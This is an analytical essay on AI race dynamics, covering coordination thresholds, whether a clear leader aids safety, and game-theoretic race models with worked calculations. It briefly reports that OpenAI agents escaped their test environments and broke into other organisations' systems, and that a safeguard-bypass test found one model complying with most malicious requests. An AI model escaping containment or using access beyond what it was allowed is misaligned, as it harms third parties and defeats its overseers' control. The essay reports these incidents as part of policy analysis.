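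"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that each party should allow for the curse by acting only when its own estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In one of the paper's calculations, the right threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. The parties could also share their evidence or accept a majority vote. A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Many independent parties can evidently pause at the same time, though these scientists had to stop for only some months and knew that a conference would follow.

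### When a smaller group is enough

An agreement may not need everybody. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players and defined *k* as the smallest number of cooperators who are better off than if nobody had cooperated, even though the rest take advantage of them. If *k* is well below the total number of players, an agreement can still benefit its members when many others stay out.

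Whether newcomers raise *k* depends on what the group is trying to do. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to share its cost, no matter how many other ships use the light. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, those who limit their catch can't benefit from doing so, however many of them there are.

Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. Suppose 100 owners have one vessel each, and 90 agree to sail only a third of the time. They have 30 vessels out at any moment, the other ten owners add 10 more, and the harbour stays clear. If there are 120 owners, all of them must take part, since 120 ÷ 3 = 40. Adding 20 owners therefore raises the necessary membership from 90 to 120.

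Joint safety research is like the lighthouse case. Three large developers could pay for it and let everyone use the results, and those results would be worth more in a larger industry with more accidents to prevent. Pacing is closer to the whaling case, because outsiders who race can cancel the benefits of everyone else's restraint. Oye draws a similar contrast between trade and embargoes. A country can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to others, but a single supplier that breaks an embargo can give the target the technology it needs.

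A small group of cooperators also has little power over free riders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, its members cannot punish free riders by ceasing to cooperate without harming themselves. They may still be able to persuade others to join them. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives conditions under which a coalition can tip a whole group from a bad outcome to a good one, and describes the smallest coalition that can do it. Tipping requires the others to prefer cooperating once enough people do. One hockey player quoted by Schelling went without a helmet only because the other players did, and thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. A developer might likewise start cooperating if it were in a stag hunt, but not if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

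Forming blocs is another way to reduce the number of parties to an agreement. Schelling shows that if two equal coalitions include everyone and can bind their members, the many-player dilemma becomes a game between two. It may then stop being a prisoner's dilemma, because each bloc is large enough to benefit from its own restraint. If the American and Chinese governments could each bind their own developers, seven new companies in California would not increase the number of signatories, although the American government would have seven more companies to police. Blocs would still leave out developers whom neither government controls, and open-source projects with no organisation that could sign.

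### Relative gains

More competitors could make some states more willing to sign. Suppose a deal would give country A 4 and country B 5. If A cares only about its position relative to B, it refuses, because it would fall behind by 1. If A also compares itself with three similar countries outside the deal, it has good reason to accept, because it would lose 1 relative to B but gain 4 on each of the others. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when there are more competitors.

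He allowed that it may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most, as the United States and China do in AI. Mosher (2003) also disputes the general result in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that it rests on two inaccurate assumptions.

The argument also depends on the kind of deal. Trade makes the partners richer relative to outsiders, whereas an agreement to slow AI development holds them back while outsiders continue. If countries A and B slow down and three others do not, A loses ground to all three. Having more countries develop AI may therefore make them more willing to pool safety research or share models without making them more willing to slow down together.

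### Losing to a cheat and suffering a disaster

How much a breach matters depends on what the parties fear. They may fear that a developer that cheats will overtake the others and win, or that it will cause a disaster that harms everyone, whoever is ahead.

When developers can copy each other's advances quickly, a company that keeps an agreement is in less danger of losing to one that cheats. Askell and colleagues list several conditions that help companies cooperate, including that a company gains little by failing to reciprocate and that the companies it lets down lose little. A short copying lag helps meet both conditions. It protects much less against a disaster, because a developer that loses control of its system does the same damage whether its rivals were three months behind or twelve.

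Suppose diffusion raises the number of developers from three to ten and shortens the copying lag from twelve months to three. Each developer still has a 5% chance of cheating, and each one that cheats has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A rough measure of the others' expected loss from cheating is the chance of a breach multiplied by the length of the lead it brings.

| | Three developers, 12-month lag | Ten developers, 3-month lag |
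|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 14% | 40% |
| Chance of a breach × months of lead | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
| Chance of a disaster | 1.5% | 4.9% |

After AI capabilities spread, a developer whose only fear is being overtaken is slightly safer, but one that fears a disaster faces more than three times the risk.

If rivals still need twelve months to reproduce a *secret* project, the expected lead rises to 4.8 months and the improvement in the second row disappears. The improvement also depends on whether a copied capability lets a country defend itself. Oye cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who explained how the spread of offensive military technology can increase the rewards for cheating. A country that quickly copies a cyberweapon can strike back with it but may still be unable to protect its own banks.

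The risk of disaster depends on which developers can cause one. If only the most advanced models are dangerous, laboratories that match last year's best model don't add to the risk. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, every developer that reaches that level adds to the risk, however far behind the leader it is, and faster copying lets more developers reach it sooner.

Olson's free-rider problem is milder when the benefit of restraint is a lower risk of catastrophe, because one developer's survival does not leave less for the others. Suppose that each developer that races has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two developers are racing, a third that holds back keeps the total risk at 9.8% instead of 14.3%. If nine are racing, a tenth that holds back keeps it at 37.0% instead of 40.1%. The tenth developer's restraint prevents about 30% less risk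 than the third's, whereas its share of a fixed benefit would be 70% smaller. But a developer that faces a 37% risk even if it holds back may still decide that avoiding another three percentage points is not worth giving up the race.

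## The case that a clear leader can cooperate better than equals

A developer with a long enough lead could hold back for a while without being overtaken. On this view, diffusion is harmful because it shortens leads and so takes away the time a leader could use to hold back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the United States and China, makes this case through two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and in the other the two countries are roughly level.

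Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. It thinks the United States could secure a longer lead by stopping Chinese companies from smuggling chips, using restricted chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models. It also expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

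A lead might therefore help by giving the leader leverage in negotiations, influence over the norms that other countries adopt, or time to spend on safety. These benefits depend on different assumptions, and a lead could bring one without the others.

### Time to spend on safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still lead. A country two months ahead that stopped for six would end up four months behind if its rival kept up the same pace. Amodei preferred to widen the gap with export controls rather than by speeding up, which leaves less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might prove futile.

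Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that a healthy lead would let democracies use up part of it, for example by delaying for six months while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. He thought a treaty between close rivals was fanciful, because either could gain a decisive lead by working in secret for a few months.

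Both men were measuring the gap between countries, but a company feels pressure from its nearest competitor, which for Anthropic is another American company. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the few laboratories at the frontier are all American. A long lead over China would not stop them from racing one another. In the interview, Amodei answered that a single law can bind every American company. The argument therefore depends on the American government using the country's lead to regulate.

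A clear leader may still refuse to slow down. In September 2026, when American models were still ahead, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reported his remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Anthropic could reply that the lead was too short to reassure anyone, but a politician who treats any loss of advantage as a defeat would also object to giving up a two-year lead.

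Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, replied to Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he is not convinced a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race can increase or reduce the danger. That result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it only loosely supports his doubt.

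Many safety measures need very little slack. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1–2%, compared with an American advantage in computing power of about ten to one. Even close rivals could bear a cost that small, so the argument from slack is more relevant to pacing, which can take months or years.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans for preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals by how much time each would provide to work on the problem. A leading company might spend a lead of two to nine months on it, and the American government might secure one to three years. Strong international cooperation could provide about ten years. On these figures, a lead is a poor substitute for an agreement, though it may be the only option if none can be reached.

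### Bargaining leverage

In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the United States also gains leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. Aschenbrenner had described such a bargain in more detail. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer its rivals a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and limits on who could build such systems, because they would know they could not win.

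The leader's willingness to sign is less certain. In the earlier truce example, a leader with a 90% chance of winning refused an equal share, so it would probably insist on terms that preserved most of its advantage. The weaker side would have to trust the leader to keep those terms. If the leader could overpower everyone else, nobody could punish it for breaking its promise of noninterference. A follower has better reason to sign earlier, while it can still retaliate, but the leader has less leverage then.

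The follower could also sabotage or attack the leader instead of signing an agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country about to gain a decisive lead would risk provoking sabotage or war. Nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to strike back, and superintelligence might make that threat useless. A rival that expected this could launch cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. In one war game they cite, countries in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

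Better security would not necessarily help. The lead disappears if the rival can keep pace by stealing the leader's research, but a rival that can't steal it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival might hold off if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner also expected strong incentives to strike first, and wanted to offer a deal partly to avert a last-ditch attack.

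This objection applies only if the lead would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that it would be, because advocates of racing believe so. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, which might not justify a war. A lead of 12 to 24 months could give either kind of advantage. Anthropic expects armies to use new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding thinks adoption will be far slower, since electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

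If Ding is right, China has less reason to attack a leader but also less reason to make concessions to one. To give the leader leverage, a lead would have to be valuable enough to bargain with but not threatening enough to provoke an attack. Such a lead may be possible, but Anthropic describes the American advantage in its favourable scenario as overwhelming. Anthropic expects that advantage to deter aggression, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive lead to invite it.

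The methods that Anthropic recommends for building the lead could also harm the negotiations. Ding says that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if inspectors come to rely on monitoring devices built into chips, though he accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that America's aggressive approach risks conflict and disrupts progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Washington also could not easily offer to lift the controls in return for an agreement, because its lead would depend on them.

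This disagreement is partly about timing. Ding warns that controls may push China to develop advanced chips and supply chains that later controls cannot reach. Chips made in China would presumably also lack American monitoring devices. Anthropic sees little evidence that China is catching up, and cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power would equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that China probably would catch up over 10 to 15 years. He considered that period almost irrelevant because he expected the critical years to come by 2030. The leverage from chip controls is therefore most useful if transformative AI arrives soon. If it takes a decade or more, the United States may have damaged relations with China for an advantage it has mostly lost by then.

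In the same interview, Amodei was sceptical that the two countries would cooperate at all. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that anything more would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. Such evidence could also persuade two equals, so a leader's leverage may matter less than whether both governments see the same danger.

### Influence over norms

A leader might also shape the rules that others follow without negotiating each one. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to attract allies and customers to American AI, which would enlarge the group of countries setting common standards and reinforce the lead. The company points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied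 with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

These figures are a reason to care whose standards spread, but they are not good evidence that a large lead makes developers careful, because the American companies built their safer models while competing closely with one another.

Technology can also spread without its makers' values. Ding cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. He adds that AI products do not divide neatly into American and Chinese ones. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Safeguards against misuse support Anthropic's argument better, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can apply them to every customer in every country.

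Open weights weaken this influence because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Even so, when reports in July 2026 suggested that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weights models, Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on such models. It called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It also argued that the proposed ban would not stop criminals, or prevent China from training a secret model for its army. The company asked for these measures instead:

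- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their own chips would allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

The restrictions on chips and distillation are meant to keep China behind, but the testing rule would apply to everyone. Anthropic says testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to take part. It thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. That interest does not depend on an American lead, so the testing rule could work between equals.

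Chinese commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. When American executives called for slower progress in September 2026, the Chinese business site Huxiu published a commentary, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), whose title compares the proposal to a famous banquet laid as a trap. It warned that if a joint slowdown relied on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, American industry standards could become the template for international rules and make it harder for China to catch up. China would then, it argued, have to accept those rules or be accused of rejecting its responsibility for safety.

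Such suspicion is convenient for a country that wants to catch up, but it can still prevent an agreement. A follower may reject even a useful safety rule if the leader wrote it and has openly said it intends to stay ahead. The follower might more easily accept rules it helped write, though the leader would then have less of the influence that Anthropic hopes to gain.

### Would the leader spend its lead?

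A leader can also use its advantage to get further ahead. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead in 2028 is 12 to 24 months and still growing. The United States might be investing heavily in safety by then, but it would not be giving up any of its lead to do so.

Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety depends on the prize. If the first country to cross some threshold wins everything, the leader loses almost nothing by spending extra months of lead on safety, and would keep some in reserve only because it could not be sure how close its rival was. If a larger lead always brings a larger reward, however, every month spent on safety reduces that reward. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, a country that let its lead shrink from ten points to five would give up 15% of world output. Anthropic itself describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line, which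 gives the leader less reason to spend its lead on safety.

A lead can also be measured in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. Those two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American laboratory could then choose among options like these.

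| Share of computing power spent on improving capabilities | Research speed relative to the Chinese laboratory | Share left for safety and other work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 times | 0% |
| 57% | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | Equal | 71% |

In the middle row, the laboratory spends a great deal on safety and still pulls ahead, so it doesn't have to choose between the two. This slack would also survive some diffusion, because a rival needs far longer to build a comparable stock of chips than to copy a model. Parrack warns, however, that the American lead in capabilities is illusory if China can steal or distil the models, and he wants to use some of the time gained by pacing to improve security. But the arithmetic doesn't require a laboratory to choose the bottom row over the top one.

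Leaders' record on safety is short and mixed. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic used its lead to give only selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, so that they could repair their software. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. By Graylin's account, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon proved about as capable, so a longer lead would have given defenders more time. The limited release is good evidence that a leader can use its position for safety, but limiting access to a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than delaying work on the next one.

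Anthropic's later conduct is harder to interpret. When Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the step his company committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators, and he wanted pacing to preserve the American lead. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. Global Times complained in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the American companies calling for restraint were still accelerating their work on new models and computing power. A leader might call for a slowdown because it is far enough ahead to accept one, or because a slowdown would protect its lead. The essay is consistent with either motive, so a better test is whether the company gives up any of its lead when its rivals have not agreed to slow down.

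OpenAI's delays were more disruptive, and it was in a weaker position. Karpf judged that Anthropic was beating it, yet OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in September 2026, after its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This shows that a company without a clear lead can stop after its own systems have gone wrong, but advocates of a long lead hope it would make restraint possible as a precaution, before such failures occur.

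## What models of a race find when rivals multiply, draw level or share results

OpenAI and Anthropic differed in their lead, recent accidents and business plans, so nobody can tell from their conduct what effect a longer lead alone would have had. In a mathematical model, a researcher can add a rival, narrow the leader's advantage or shrink the prize while keeping everything else the same, but the results depend on the researcher's assumptions.

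### A leader with a rival close behind

The model that Ding cited against Anthropic comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster ruins every team equally.

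A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0, it does not care which team wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing one just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, more than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety level to 0.4. The second team could then win only by going below 0.2, and it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

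This supports the case for a clear leader. A leader that was 0.5 ahead could take every precaution, while two tied teams would take none, making disaster certain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, tied firms may both pause while their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle.

How careful the leader is also depends on enmity. Diffusion may reduce enmity, because losing matters less to a team that can soon copy the winner. If diffusion halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be as careful as before, but if it halved only the lead, the leader would be half as careful.

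A promise to share profits reduces enmity without changing the size of the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the firms pledge half, and value a dollar given away at 60% of a dollar kept. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.64.

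Teams in the original model cannot sign agreements, but it is easy to calculate what an agreement would be worth to them. With an enmity of 0.5, two level teams each expect 0 from an open race. If both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning and would expect 0.75. Either could then guarantee a win by relaxing its precautions very slightly, and would expect almost 1. A leader that was 0.5 ahead would expect 1 with or without an agreement, so it would gain nothing by signing. Drawing level therefore makes the teams much more willing to sign but also gives them a reason to cheat, as in the earlier truce between two countries.

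### More teams, and what they know about each other

The effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know and on how much skill matters (μ). A weak team can overtake stronger ones by cutting corners when μ is low, but usually not when μ is high. The table shows the probability of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
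|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 9.7% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five lowers the risk in only one case, where capability matters a lot and each team knows nothing about its rivals. The most capable team wins, so the winner cuts corners only when every team's capability is below the threshold for doing so. With two teams and μ = 5, that threshold is 1.5, and both teams fall below it 9% of the time. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, so each team is more likely to cut corners, but all five fall below it only 7.8% of the time. Even when the winner of the five cuts corners, its capability is usually close to the threshold.

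When the teams know everyone's capability, extra teams increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the best two. Frontier developers know one another's capabilities only in part, since they can test released models but do not know exactly what their rivals are training. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to ensure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

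### Races in which a small lead settles the outcome

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the choice between speed and safety, but models two states and makes the outcome uncertain. A state whose score is higher by *d* has odds of winning of exp(*md*) to 1, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, it wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20.

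More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. When the states do not know each other's capabilities, any risk above zero rises with decisiveness. When they do, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of that case, the risk rises sharply with decisiveness at first, then dips slightly once *m* exceeds 20.

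Diffusion could raise or lower decisiveness. If rivals can copy an advance before the leader has used it, a small lead does less to decide the race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (*m*) to be high when researchers know clearly what will work, and diffusion spreads that knowledge. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had much better estimates and expected a bomb soon. OpenAI's o1 may have had a similar effect by showing competitors that reasoning models worked.

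States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they are close. In the paper's main simulation, openness is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches about 6, after which secrecy is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The example shows a state speeding up when it wrongly believed it was behind, but it doesn't show that the state took fewer precautions.

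The loser of a race can also cause an accident. Suppose overall safety depends equally on both states' precautions. If enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's precautions counted, unless full precautions are still its best choice. Each state is less careful because part of the benefit of its precautions goes to a rival it would hate to see win. So a newcomer with little chance of winning can still make a race more dangerous if it tests systems that could cause a disaster.

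### Racing towards something that firms expect to be bad

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, rather than teams that each pick a safety level. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

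Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for every firm, success would bring the winner 100, and there is a 60% chance that whoever builds AGI causes a catastrophe. A firm with no rivals would then have an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 from building it. If nine other firms are racing, a firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −60. If it joins as a tenth equal competitor and the risk stays the same, its expected payoff is −60 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = −56. Joining is worthwhile unless it raises the risk of catastrophe by more than about 3.6 percentage points.

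All ten firms would sign a ban, since 0 is better than −56. On these numbers none would cheat, because AGI is worth −20 even to the winner. But a firm working in secret while the others kept the ban would have less reason to hurry. If it took more care and reduced the risk to 30%, AGI would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 to it, and it would be tempted to cheat. A crowded race can therefore make firms want a ban that some of them would break.

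More computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but beyond the critical number of firms it increases the risk. By this argument, cheaper chips are more dangerous when they also bring in new developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation or the entry of a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances.

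Diffusion also makes rivals' technology more alike. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that this similarity makes firms more likely to release AI too early when moving first brings an advantage. They also find that a firm may wait too long because it would rather learn from what happens to its rivals' products.

### The value of another month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how long a race would last from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

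The danger of losing control rises as models become more capable and when labs improve them quickly, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. A slower race gives those researchers more time before each dangerous step, but it also means living longer with models that are already dangerous.

Gan measures the total danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means an 11% probability of catastrophe. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces this total. A lab will accept the delay only if *V* is high enough, and Gan calls the necessary level its hurdle. The hurdle depends on five quantities:

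- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the discount rate, which is how much less a lab values a payoff that arrives a month later (0.25%).
- *P* is the prize for commercial leadership, which only one lab wins.
- *B* is what each surviving lab's business is worth without the prize. Gan assumes that *P* is three times *B*.
- *k* is how strongly a head start affects the contest for the prize. Gan uses 7.5% a month, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

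Suppose all the labs are level and one considers finishing a month earlier. Its systems account for one *N*th of the industry's danger, so hurrying adds *V* ÷ *N* to the hazard. The lab gains *r* by being paid sooner.

The lab's chance of the prize is 1 ÷ *N* when all are level, and a month's head start also raises that chance by about *k* × (1 ÷ *N*) × (1 − 1 ÷ *N*). Multiplying this increase by *P* gives the expected gain. Dividing that gain by the lab's expected stake, *P* ÷ *N* + *B*, gives *k*(*N* − 1)*P* ÷ [*N*(*P* + *NB*)], a proportion that can be compared with *r*.

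The lab stops speeding up when the extra hazard equals the two gains together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*P* ÷ (*P* + *NB*).

For three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 8.25% a month. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, each lab would take the whole hazard into account and none could gain on the others. The hurdle would then fall to *r*, or 0.25% a month.

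| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, *k* halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
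| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

With four labs, the research share reaches its maximum, because only the 5% for safety is left. Under the common rule the research share is tiny, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate it would grow nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even a tiny share would eventually support a great deal of research.

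These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose *k* to produce that share. The row for three labs therefore restates the scenario, and the other rows show how far the results move from it when one input changes.

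The contest for the prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Racing carries more risk than a common rule because labs compete for the prize and because each counts only part of the danger it creates. Each cause makes the other worse, so the share of the added risk attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. When the two orders are averaged, the contest accounts for 65% of the added risk if a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but 44% if that chance is 25%. In the less dangerous case, copying that made first place less valuable would do less to make the race safe.

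### Lower stakes against more labs

Diffusion raises the hurdle by adding labs, which increases *N*. It should also lower the hurdle by making copying faster, which reduces *k*, because a head start brings fewer lasting customers when rivals soon offer something as good. The next table compares these effects using Gan's formula and baseline numbers. Its last column gives the reduction in *k* needed to bring the hurdle back to 8.25%, the level for three labs.

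| Labs | Hurdle at full *k* (%) | Hurdle with *k* halved (%) | Reduction in *k* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.25 | 4.5 | None |
| 4 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 25% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 38% |
| 6 | 14.0 | 7.75 | 46% |
| 7 | 15.25 | 8.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 18.1 | 10.3 | 63% |

If diffusion halves *k*, each lab will race less hard than before if the field grows from three labs to six, but harder if it grows to seven. Halving *k* is a large change, because a one-year lead would then multiply a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.6. No reduction in *k* can offset unlimited entry, because the other part of the hurdle, *Nr*, reaches 8.25% by itself at 33 labs.

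Diffusion might instead shrink the prize without changing how much a head start helps to win it. Halving *P* lowers the hurdle for three labs to 5.75%. The hurdle is back to about 8.2% with five labs and reaches 9% with six, so a smaller prize leaves room for fewer new labs than a smaller *k* does.

These comparisons assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. This would be roughly right if new labs divided up the existing danger, but a new lab might bring as much danger as the old ones. Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard. The hurdle becomes

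3*r* + 3*k*(1 − 1 ÷ *N*)*P* ÷ (*P* + *NB*).

Each lab's individual risk peaks at 8.25% with three labs, then falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. It falls because each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so races a little less hard. The overall risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tests, because more labs can cause a catastrophe.

In this version, halving *k* still roughly offsets doubling the number of labs. With three labs and half the original *k*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 51%. If six labs worked at the same speed, that chance would be 0.51 × 0.51 = 26%, leaving a 74% risk. Their hurdle would be slightly lower, at 3.9% instead of 4.5%, so they would work more slowly and the risk would be somewhat less. It would still be close to the original 75%, so copying would have made first place much less valuable but barely reduced the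 risk.

### What an agreement would be worth to each lab

We can also use Gan's figures to estimate roughly how willing a lab is to sign and how tempted it is to cheat. The first row below is a lab's expected payoff under the common rule divided by its payoff from racing. The second shows how much its payoff rises for each month it secretly brings its arrival forward while the others obey the rule, and applies to small amounts of cheating.

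| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs | Three labs, *k* halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the rule, relative to racing | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 4.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Gain for each month of cheating | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

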